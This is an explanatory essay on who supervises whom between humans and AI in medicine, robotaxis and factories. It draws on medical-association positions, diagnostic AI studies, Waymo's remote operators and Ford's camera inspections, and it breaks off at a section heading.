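# Humans Supervising AI and AI Supervising Humans in Medicine, Robotics and Factories

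## What supervising means in a clinic, on a road and in a factory

Artificial intelligence (AI) now reads medical scans, drives taxis and inspects parts on production lines. In most of these settings, a supervisor, either a person or a second machine, watches the work and can question, stop or change it. Some people argue that humans should supervise AI, others that AI can safely work without a human check on each decision, and others that AI should supervise humans because it catches mistakes they miss. They disagree about accuracy, speed of response, the loss of human skill and accountability for harm. A supervisor's work also differs considerably between a hospital, a street and a car plant.

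### Three cases

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates human oversight in the clinic with a patient who may have a bleed in the brain. A CT scanner takes X-ray pictures of the head in slices, and an AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, makes the diagnosis from the pictures and the tool's output. The radiologist supervises the tool and can overrule it for that patient. A senior radiologist also audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for decline in the tool's accuracy.

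When a power cut puts out the traffic lights at a junction, the software in a driverless taxi from Waymo, an American robotaxi company, treats the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first sends a remote worker a question about whether it is safe to go, then waits for the reply, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The worker partly supervises the car, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the reply as advice that the driving software can use or reject, so each side checks the other.

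In the factory, AI supervises people. Ford mounts ordinary smartphones at inspection stations, where they photograph each assembly step as a worker completes it. Software compares the picture with models of correctly assembled parts and returns a yes or a no, according to MVPro Media, a trade outlet, which counts nearly 700 such inspection points in North American plants. Fortune (2026) reports that the cameras check hose and electrical connections, among other things. This is an AI check, meaning an AI system that reviews a person's work and warns of, or blocks, likely errors. Ford told WardsAuto that the system had made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 faults that a worker might have missed, which works out to one flag for every 375 inspections. These figures don't show how many of the flags were false alarms.

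### The supervisor's powers

Supervising can mean watching, advising, vetoing, taking over or setting the rules beforehand, and a supervisor may have some of these powers without the others.

Supervisors first need to see what is happening, but they also need a way to act on it. A Waymo remote worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, study a 3D image of what its sensors detect, and rewind the feeds to work out what has just happened (Waymo, 2024). After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in the middle of a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video, nearly two minutes long, in which people who could see the problem but had no way to fix it plead with the car to go.

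An adviser can correct a mistake only if the other side accepts the advice. A veto is stronger because it stops a decision from taking effect, as when a radiologist strikes out a false alarm. Taking over goes further, because the supervisor then does the work. Waymo's remote workers answer questions and do not drive the cars, but during a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, police, fire or other emergency staff twice switched a Waymo car out of autonomous driving and moved it manually.

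The power to set rules beforehand is easy to overlook because the people who set them may not be present when the machine acts. In the head-scan scenario, a hospital committee can restrict the AI tool to certain groups of patients. That decision affects thousands of readings and may do more for safety than any single veto.

When a human and a machine disagree, one of them must have final authority, the right to decide what happens. The radiologist has final authority over the diagnosis. On the road, the driving software has it over the car's next movement, and the company has it over whether the car operates at all. Waymo used its authority during the power cut, when it suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 in the evening.

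Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped to found the study of how people supervise machines, divided supervision by activity instead. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), supervision consists of planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming are ways of setting rules, monitoring and diagnosing depend on sight, and intervening covers advice, veto and takeover. Learning matches none of the powers, but it leads to changes in the rules. After the power cut, for example, Waymo added an internal alert for surges of questions about dead traffic lights. It also built a way to mark a blacked-out district so that cars there send fewer questions.

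### In the loop, on the loop, on call

Three common phrases describe how closely a person supervises the machine. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human on call, no one watches continuously, but a person responds when the machine signals for help.

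Writers use the phrases loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives a good example of a human in the loop, in which an AI system picks candidates for a clinical trial and a researcher confirms each choice against the patient's history. Its example of a human on the loop is a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags those it cannot handle. But a person who only waits for such flags is on call rather than on the loop. Someone who watches the system may spot a mistake it failed to flag, whereas someone on call sees only the cases it flags.

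Waymo's remote workers are on call. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is too many for one person to watch carefully at once.

The time available for a decision limits which of these arrangements can work. Waymo gives a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and an American operations centre, and 250 for a centre abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds in transit, not counting the time a person needs to look and think. A car at 30 miles an hour travels four to seven metres in that time, so a remote operator cannot approve emergency braking. Supervision at this speed has to come from rules that people set in advance or from another machine, such as a safety controller, a simple certified system that stops a robot at a fixed limit.

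When there are minutes to spare, all three arrangements are possible, provided that enough people are free. During the San Francisco power cut, too few were. Cars had been crossing dark junctions without notable trouble since noon, but at about five o'clock they began sending requests faster than the remote workers could answer them. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions, adding to the congestion. Each request was easy to answer, but too many arrived at once. Any on-call arrangement has this weakness, because one event can cause every machine to send a request at the same time.

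Decisions that can wait for days, such as those in trial recruitment, leave time for approval and second opinions. So do design decisions at Ford, where veteran engineers hold mandatory weekly reviews to find possible points of failure before a design reaches the factory floor.

Kandikatla and Radeljić would choose the arrangement by risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are high or medium and on the loop where they are low. They concede that review causes delay and can hinder urgent decisions, for instance in emergency medicine. Braking for a pedestrian carries about as much risk as any decision a machine makes, yet no person has time to approve it. The time available therefore limits how much supervision a person can give a decision while it is being made, even when the risk calls for more.

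### Levels of automation

The idea that control can pass from person to machine by degrees comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of these vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines could not yet do such work, so they proposed supervisory control as an alternative. In supervisory control, a person gives instructions to a computer, the computer runs the machine through its own sensors and motors, and the person monitors the result.

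The scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. On the next few, the computer offers options, then narrows them down or recommends one. Authority shifts from the person to the computer in the middle of the scale. At level five the computer carries out its choice only if the person approves. At level six it gives the person time to object and goes ahead if no objection comes. At level seven it acts and then reports what it did. Above that it may not report at all, and at level ten it decides and acts without regard to the person.

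Level five is the human in the loop, and level six is one form of the human on the loop. The default matters because a distracted supervisor halts the work at level five but lets every error through at level six. The human on call has no fixed place on the scale, because the level changes from moment to moment. A Waymo car drives most of its route near the top of the scale. When it stops at a dark junction to wait for confirmation, it drops to something like level five, although its software may still not act on the answer.

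In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and he answers that the original report never set out to provide any. The scale is also limited because it covers who decides in detail but gives little information about which part of the job the machine is doing.

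Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed both problems. They divided any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the head-scan case, the machine does much of the analysis, and the doctor decides and acts. Ford's cameras capture and analyse images of work done by hand. A Waymo car handles all four stages, and the remote worker helps mainly with analysis, by judging what an odd arrangement of traffic cones means or whether a junction is clear.

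The paper also gave designers a procedure. They first pick a stage and a tentative level of automation, then ask how that level would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. They consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision only if those effects are acceptable. This order reflects the paper's main claim, that automation changes human work rather than just replacing it. For example, a doctor who used to search a scan and now judges a machine's marks on it has a different job, and may be better or worse at it.

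### Conditions for effective oversight

A supervisor with full formal powers may still fail to prevent harm. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues sets out what effective oversight requires. It grew out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, which brought together researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Part of the motive was Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer and less severe.

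This oversight works in layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting across many patients and retrains the tool. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer orders retraining based on reports from patients. One person can fill several of these roles, and people in one layer can pass problems to those in another.

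Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection: the overseer picks up cues and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. The right information has to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a sound grasp of the situation. The action must also be feasible, given the resources it takes and the number of times the person has to repeat it. The San Francisco power cut illustrates the last condition, because the remote workers could see the junctions and had permission to answer but could not answer often enough.

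*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier account by Sterz and colleagues that puts more weight on the overseer's state of mind. In that account, an overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (not being exhausted, for example) and fitting intentions (a wish to do the job properly). Faas and colleagues saw how working conditions affect the last two when they gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many participants went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops on exam marking cannot establish how radiologists behave, but they do show how a reasonable-sounding duty to check everything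 can wear down the person who has it.

Effectiveness also has three levels. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must spot a wrong output that looks like a correct one. The most demanding is synergy, in which human and machine together do better than either alone.

The evidence for the framework is modest. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template can therefore find gaps on paper, but these exercises did not test whether filling them reduces harm.

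### Who can supervise whom

The Dagstuhl framework defines overseers as human, but most of its conditions apply to machines as well. For example, a camera lacks information if it cannot see the back of a connector, and it lacks authority if workers are allowed to ignore its warnings. If machines can also be supervisors, there are four pairings of supervisor and supervised, and companies already use examples of them. The AI-over-AI example is the loosest fit, because helping to improve another system is a weaker role than having the power to stop it. In *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, Dent (2026) describes ReD, a virtual driver that Waymo made to help its cars avoid accidents.

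| Pairing | Deployed example |
|---|---|
| Human over AI | Waymo's managers suspend the robotaxi service during a power cut |
| AI over human | Ford's smartphone cameras check assembly work |
| Each checking the other | A remote worker advises a Waymo car, whose software can reject the advice |
| AI over AI | Waymo's virtual driver ReD helps to improve its robotaxis |

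## The case for humans supervising AI

Medical associations have made the most detailed case for humans supervising AI. They support doctors using AI and accept that it will take over many tasks, but want a clinician to keep final authority over each patient's care. They and their allies offer four arguments: people know things that are never entered in the records, treatment involves values, a faulty model repeats its mistakes, and only a person can be held responsible for the result.

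### The doctors' position

In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities for doctors: keeping patients' trust through human contact, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training new doctors. It does not defend every task that doctors now perform. AI can supply information and find patterns, but doctors weigh the competing risks and decide according to each patient's circumstances and goals. The AMA argues that patients will still rely on doctors for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

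The AMA's delegates were blunter two months earlier, when they adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment, and it wants regular audits of the software.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose 163,000 members are mostly specialists in adult medicine, would allow AI slightly more autonomy. Its June 2024 policy, discussed in *Annals On Call* by Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024), was that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. The ACP (2026) published an ethics paper in August 2026. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the paper accepts autonomous clinical AI, meaning AI that diagnoses or treats without a clinician approving each case, but only rarely and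 for simple, low-risk decisions. For these decisions the ACP accepts a human on call, provided a clinician is always available to become involved. It also treats deskilling, losing a skill by leaving it to a machine, as an ethical issue, because a doctor who has lost the skill can no longer catch the machine's errors.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School concede the most about what AI can do. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which accepts that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. They expect it to improve. They still want clinicians to make the treatment decisions, so better diagnostic software would not refute their argument.

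### Facts that never reach the record

Good care depends on facts about the patient, and many of these are never recorded. Doctors write notes in a hurry and leave out half-formed worries and impressions. An AI system that works from the record cannot use what is missing. A doctor who has met the patient may know that she lives alone and could not manage a complicated course of drugs, and can therefore see that a recommendation is wrong for her even if it fits her record.

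Some evidence comes from cancer care, where hospitals bring specialists together in tumour boards to plan treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reviews studies of AI in these meetings. The AI systems often recommended treatments that matched the guidelines but overlooked a reason why the particular patient should not have them. In one study, AI and the specialists agreed less often about patients aged 70 or over and those in poor physical condition. Disagreement alone does not show that the specialists were right. Some of the overlooked reasons were presumably in the patient's record, in which case the AI had the information but used it badly.

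One objection is that AI can collect the missing facts itself. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, makes this case with Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. They list five tasks at which they think AI rivals or outperforms doctors, starting with getting relevant information from patients.

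Defenders of the doctor's role reply that a test interview is easier than clinical practice. Google DeepMind's AMIE, introduced in January 2024, beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. But *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in favour of AI "teammates", points out that it did so by text, with unlimited time and no real patients. AI has improved a great deal since then, and this argument will weaken if newer systems do well with real patients.

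Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sides with the doctors overall. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees with Emanuel that AI will eventually be able to summarize a patient's problem accurately from a messy real case. Doctors' only remaining advantage would then be that patients tell some things only to a person they trust, though some patients may confide more readily in a machine.

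### Choosing which risks to take

Parsons and Rodman put more weight on treatment. Unlike a diagnosis, a choice of treatment often has no single correct answer. One drug may extend life longer than another but have harsher side effects. Doctors can use medical evidence to estimate the odds, but not to determine how much an extra year is worth to a particular patient. Trials also cover some populations better than others, and many patients have several illnesses or want something that the trial did not measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," Parsons and Rodman write, and they conclude that a clinician should make that choice with the patient and take responsibility for it.

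In one study covered by the tumour-board review, for example, AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the human boards did, and the humans more often took quality of life into account. According to the review, when several treatments have good evidence behind them, AI typically picks one without a clear justification. This choice is a value judgement that the patient may not notice.

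John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the *JAMA* piece along similar lines. He does not think that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. *Beyond autonomy* describes a Stanford experiment that gives him some support, because success at separate tasks did not ensure success at the whole diagnosis. Researchers combined the best AI agent for each part of a diagnosis and got 67.7% accuracy, against 77.4% for less capable agents that worked together better. But the better result also came from AI alone, so the experiment shows that good coordination helps without showing that a doctor is needed.

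The main difficulty for Parsons and Rodman's argument is that the values at stake belong to the patient, and doctors can misjudge them too. A machine could ask the patient how she feels about each outcome and then lay out the options. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's answer is that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician. Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly. These are good reasons for a patient to want a doctor's help and to object to a machine that picks the treatment by itself, but they are much weaker objections to one that helps the patient choose.

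### One fault, thousands of patients

Every AI model makes mistakes, and a model used in many hospitals will repeat the same mistake with similar patients in all of them. Doctors differ in training, experience and habits, so they err more independently, and one may catch what another missed. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* notes that harmful AI errors can therefore have a greater impact than those of any individual clinician.

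Computer scientists call the problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theory that when institutions share a model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. If three doctors each miss 5% of cases and their errors are fully independent, all three miss the same case once in 8,000, but if they all rely on one model that misses 5%, this happens once in 20. A patient who seeks a second opinion then gets the same wrong answer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) observes that "try another place" therefore offers much less protection when errors are correlated.

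*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* gives two cases from American health care:

- Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that picked out patients for extra help and, by this account, covered about 200 million people. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, which makes people who receive too little care look healthier than they are. Correcting the target would have raised the figure for Black patients picked out for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.
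- The health-records company Epic sold a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63.

Relying on doctors instead of AI also carries serious risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults a year in outpatient care, and that diagnostic errors of all kinds kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year. Doctors err independently of one another, but that does not lower the total. A thousand doctors who each miss one case in 20 miss as many cases as a shared model with the same error rate would across the same patients, and a model with a lower rate would miss fewer.

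Doctors' errors are not fully independent either. In Tradeoffs' *We Can’t Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter recalls a study from Atlanta in which white patients received more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. He worries that AI could spread such biases, but on balance he expects it to find and reduce them better than people do. Developers can also correct a model once for everyone who uses it, which no one can do with doctors.

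But someone has to find the fault first. In both American cases, researchers found it by studying results across many patients, and a doctor approving one case at a time would have had little chance of seeing it. Repeated errors are therefore a stronger argument for outside audits than for a human in the loop. A second AI system may help less than it seems to, because models that share components may also share errors, a possibility that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses.

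A doctor who approves each case adds protection only if she would not make the machine's mistake herself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes her more likely to repeat that mistake. Trials of human review measure the size of this effect. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees raised the problem of AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's errors usually show, for instance in a hesitant voice, but that a junior doctor may be unable to question a confident machine.

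### Someone to answer for the outcome

Doctors often have to act before they can be sure, so some of their decisions will turn out badly and someone must answer for them. Parsons and Rodman argue that only a person can do this, because it requires a stake in how the decision turns out. A doctor can lose a licence, a reputation or a patient's trust, while software has nothing to lose. They also think that accountability improves the decision, because a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently. The AMA takes a similar position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which says that AI cannot be.

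A patient might reasonably prefer a system that makes fewer mistakes to a doctor who makes more but can apologise for them. Companies can also answer for harm, by paying compensation or withdrawing a product. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised a further question with Wachter, about fairness to the doctor. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter describes a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system because it was right the last 20 times, and who gets sued by the patient when it goes wrong.

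Parsons and Rodman offer a partial answer. In their view, a doctor owns a decision only if she thinks it through and has something to lose if it goes wrong. A doctor who signs off hundreds of outputs with no time to think fails that test, and so does any hospital that keeps her there mainly to take the blame. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA published a further framework in October 2026 on how doctors and other parties should share responsibility for clinical AI. Once several parties share responsibility, the need for a person to be accountable no longer proves that a doctor must approve every case. The medical director of an AI clinic, for example, could have a stake in its results without seeing each patient.

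### Wachter's tiers of care

In his book *A Giant Leap*, as Emanuel and his co-authors summarise it, Wachter predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He told Tradeoffs that this basic tier would be safe, generally effective and perhaps more convenient, but less personal. He said people who could afford a human doctor would pay for one, though "maybe" with "no greater clinical outcomes".

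He is also more willing than the AMA to let machines work alone. A study he cites found that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to deliver the recommended preventive care. Requiring doctors to oversee everything could therefore leave many patients with no care. He told Health Populi that AI might treat high blood pressure, high cholesterol or a urinary tract infection by itself, while doctors handle complex or emotionally difficult problems. He is "rooting for the humans" but wants researchers to test the value of human involvement, including whether adding a doctor makes the AI's decisions worse.

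### What clinicians want

In *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, a survey by the doctor-polling company Sermo, 99% of respondents agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. When asked for the single most important safeguard, 53% chose mandatory physician review. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight.

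Sermo surveyed a small sample of 116 American clinicians on 30 July 2026 and collected every answer within five hours. It calls them physicians, but they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They have a stake in the answer, since their income and standing depend partly on how much authority they keep. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company, have interests on the other side.

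Respondents agreed less on other questions. While 42% wanted a physician to review every AI recommendation before a patient sees it, 49% would allow exceptions in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would skip the review in most situations. They were also much less united about who should be accountable when AI medical advice causes harm than about keeping authority. Only 27% chose physicians, and 29% chose regulators. These answers do not contradict the others, because the question covered advice that patients may follow without seeing a doctor.

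### From medicine to robots and factories

Of the four arguments, the one about repeated errors applies best here. A fault in the software that Waymo's cars share could affect the whole fleet at once. A milder version of this problem occurred during the San Francisco power cut, when many cars sent a request that made sense for one car but together overwhelmed the remote workers. The managers who suspended the service were the useful supervisors because, like auditors in medicine, they could see beyond a single case.

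The argument from local knowledge applies partly to cars and factories. Bystanders in Austin could see that a stopped Waymo car was blocking an ambulance, and an experienced assembly worker may know that a part that looks defective in a photograph is fine. On the road, however, there is often no time to consult people with such knowledge.

Value judgements matter less at the moment of action, because the question is factual, such as whether a hose connection is secure. People make those judgements earlier, when engineers decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more faults, or when a robotaxi company decides how cautiously its cars should drive.

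Accountability carries over too, but different people are accountable. A Waymo remote worker gives advice that the car's software can reject, so it would be hard to blame that worker for the car's next move. The company's managers choose the software and the number of staff, and they can stop the service. By Parsons and Rodman's test, the managers are accountable for the outcome because they reason about those decisions and have a stake in the result.

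## The case for AI working without a human check on each decision

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the two Khoslas think that leaving final authority with clinicians, as the medical associations want, will start to harm patients once AI is clearly better than doctors at a task. Their *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers only cognitive work, such as making a diagnosis or adjusting a dose. Their argument has three premises:

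1. AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who checks and corrects it makes the results worse.

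If all three are true, AI working alone will do these tasks better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Owens reports that the authors expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Many doctors were furious, according to Vinay Prasad, who is also a doctor. He is surprised that anyone would call the central claim impossible, given what AI now does in mathematics.

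### Interviewing patients

The evidence on interviewing comes mainly from AMIE, Google's conversational system. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes a randomised trial modelled on medical students' practical exams, in which actors play patients. Twenty primary care doctors and 20 actors took part. The actors consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, without knowing which was which. This early version of the paper has 149 scenarios, while the *JAMA* article cites results from 159.

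Physicians then rated the consultations. The first three rows below show the share of favourable ratings, from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The last row shows the share of cases with appropriate treatment, from epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
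| Reviewing symptoms across the body | 88% | 35% |
| Taking a medical history | 85% | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |

These gaps are large, but text chat puts doctors at a disadvantage because they usually see and hear their patients. The actors playing patients were medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, who probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients do. The trial did not cover children, psychiatry or intensive care.

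A newer trial, reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), removes the first problem. In its 100 scenarios, doctors see the patient on video, and AMIE works by either video or text. The scenarios include things to see and hear, and examinations that the patient carries out under guidance, but the patients are still actors.

### Diagnosing published cases

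For diagnosis, the *JAMA* article relies partly on a test of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 377 cases from a long-running *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert works through a difficult hospital case before learning the answer. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. Adam Rodman, who wants doctors to keep treatment decisions, co-wrote the study, so this evidence does not come only from people who want AI to work alone.

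The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, in which 20 internists worked on 302 cases from the series. According to the *JAMA* paper, these doctors put the right diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases. Buckley and colleagues give 24% for doctors who could search electronically, so the lower figure is apparently for doctors who could not. The model scored higher than both figures, but 24% is the fairer comparison because doctors at work can look things up.

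A harder problem is that in the published cases, someone has already gathered the facts, ordered the tests and left out most of what did not matter. When Buckley and colleagues showed o3 only the first event in each patient's story, its top ten diagnoses included the right one just 27% of the time. With only the images and tables, it put the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases. Much of its success therefore depended on work that doctors had already done.

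In a later version of the study, the team rebuilt its system on a newer model and tried it on summary letters about patients whose illnesses had gone unexplained despite extensive tests. A national research network had since diagnosed 26 of these patients, and the system named the specific disease or gene for 13 of them. Clinicians wrote these letters too, but earlier doctors had failed to diagnose the patients, so getting half right is impressive.

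### Gathering the evidence step by step

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather the facts of a case itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the same journal into simulated investigations. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate AI model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, that model makes up a plausible result.

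MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the group's work for consistency. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

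The journal *Science* published the main results in October 2026, two months after the *JAMA* article. MAI-DxO solved about 83% of the 304 cases. Generalist doctors solved 36% with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

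The *JAMA* paper used an earlier comparison on 56 cases, in which the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet and MAI-DxO was right about four times as often. Allowing reference materials cuts the advantage to 2.3 times, which is still large. That figure probably still overstates the advantage on the hardest cases, because hospitals would send such patients to specialists or a team, and no specialists took part. The emergency results are more relevant to everyday care, although EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

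The evidence on choosing tests is more mixed. In the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, o3 by itself incurred an estimated $7,850 in costs per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, reduced this to $2,397 with slightly better accuracy. In a separate study of 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians (Cheng, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). So only some AI systems choose tests economically. Extra tests also produce false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary treatment.

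Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to real practice by giving an OpenAI reasoning model actual cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often beat doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). However, the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's mistakes could not affect their care.

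### Fifteen days to the right dose

Of these four main studies, only the insulin trial had real patients whose treatment depended on the machine. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin. Patients with the speaker reported their blood sugar each day and got a new dose when they needed one. Half of them reached the optimal dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care group had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. Neither group had a dangerous episode of low blood sugar.

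The speaker did better mainly because it adjusted doses more often, 7.3 times per patient on average against 1.6 in usual care. Both groups saw clinicians equally rarely, and in usual care those visits were the main chance to change a dose. The AI's judgement was not the reason, because the speaker used AI to hold the conversation while fixed rules from medical guidelines set the dose. A clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the rules for each patient.

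The trial is therefore good evidence that waiting for a doctor to approve each change can harm patients, but weak evidence that AI decides better than doctors. It was also small, relied largely on patients' own reports, and may have overstated the benefit because blood sugar rose in the comparison group.

Software that learns has not always done better than simple rules. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers a trial of a system that adapted mealtime doses to each person with type 1 diabetes. The system controlled blood sugar no better than a standard calculator. The 33 participants accepted 79% of its recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

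### Will the gap widen?

The second premise has good support on the AI side. In the 2025 Microsoft study, GPT-4o solved 49% of the cases by itself, and o3, which OpenAI released about a year later, solved 79%. The *JAMA* article uses this kind of progress to dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, since 80 of those studies tested older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, because an old model's failure is weak evidence that a new one will fail, though a new model can probably still do what an old one did well.

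Progress may be uneven, though. Average scores could keep rising while particular weaknesses remain. In some recent studies, doctors matched or beat AI, for instance when diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder or when patients had unusual symptoms. Models can also still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up.

There is less evidence for the claim that doctors will get worse. The claim relies partly on a study of specialists who had grown used to AI help with colonoscopies.

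### Why a reviewer might do harm

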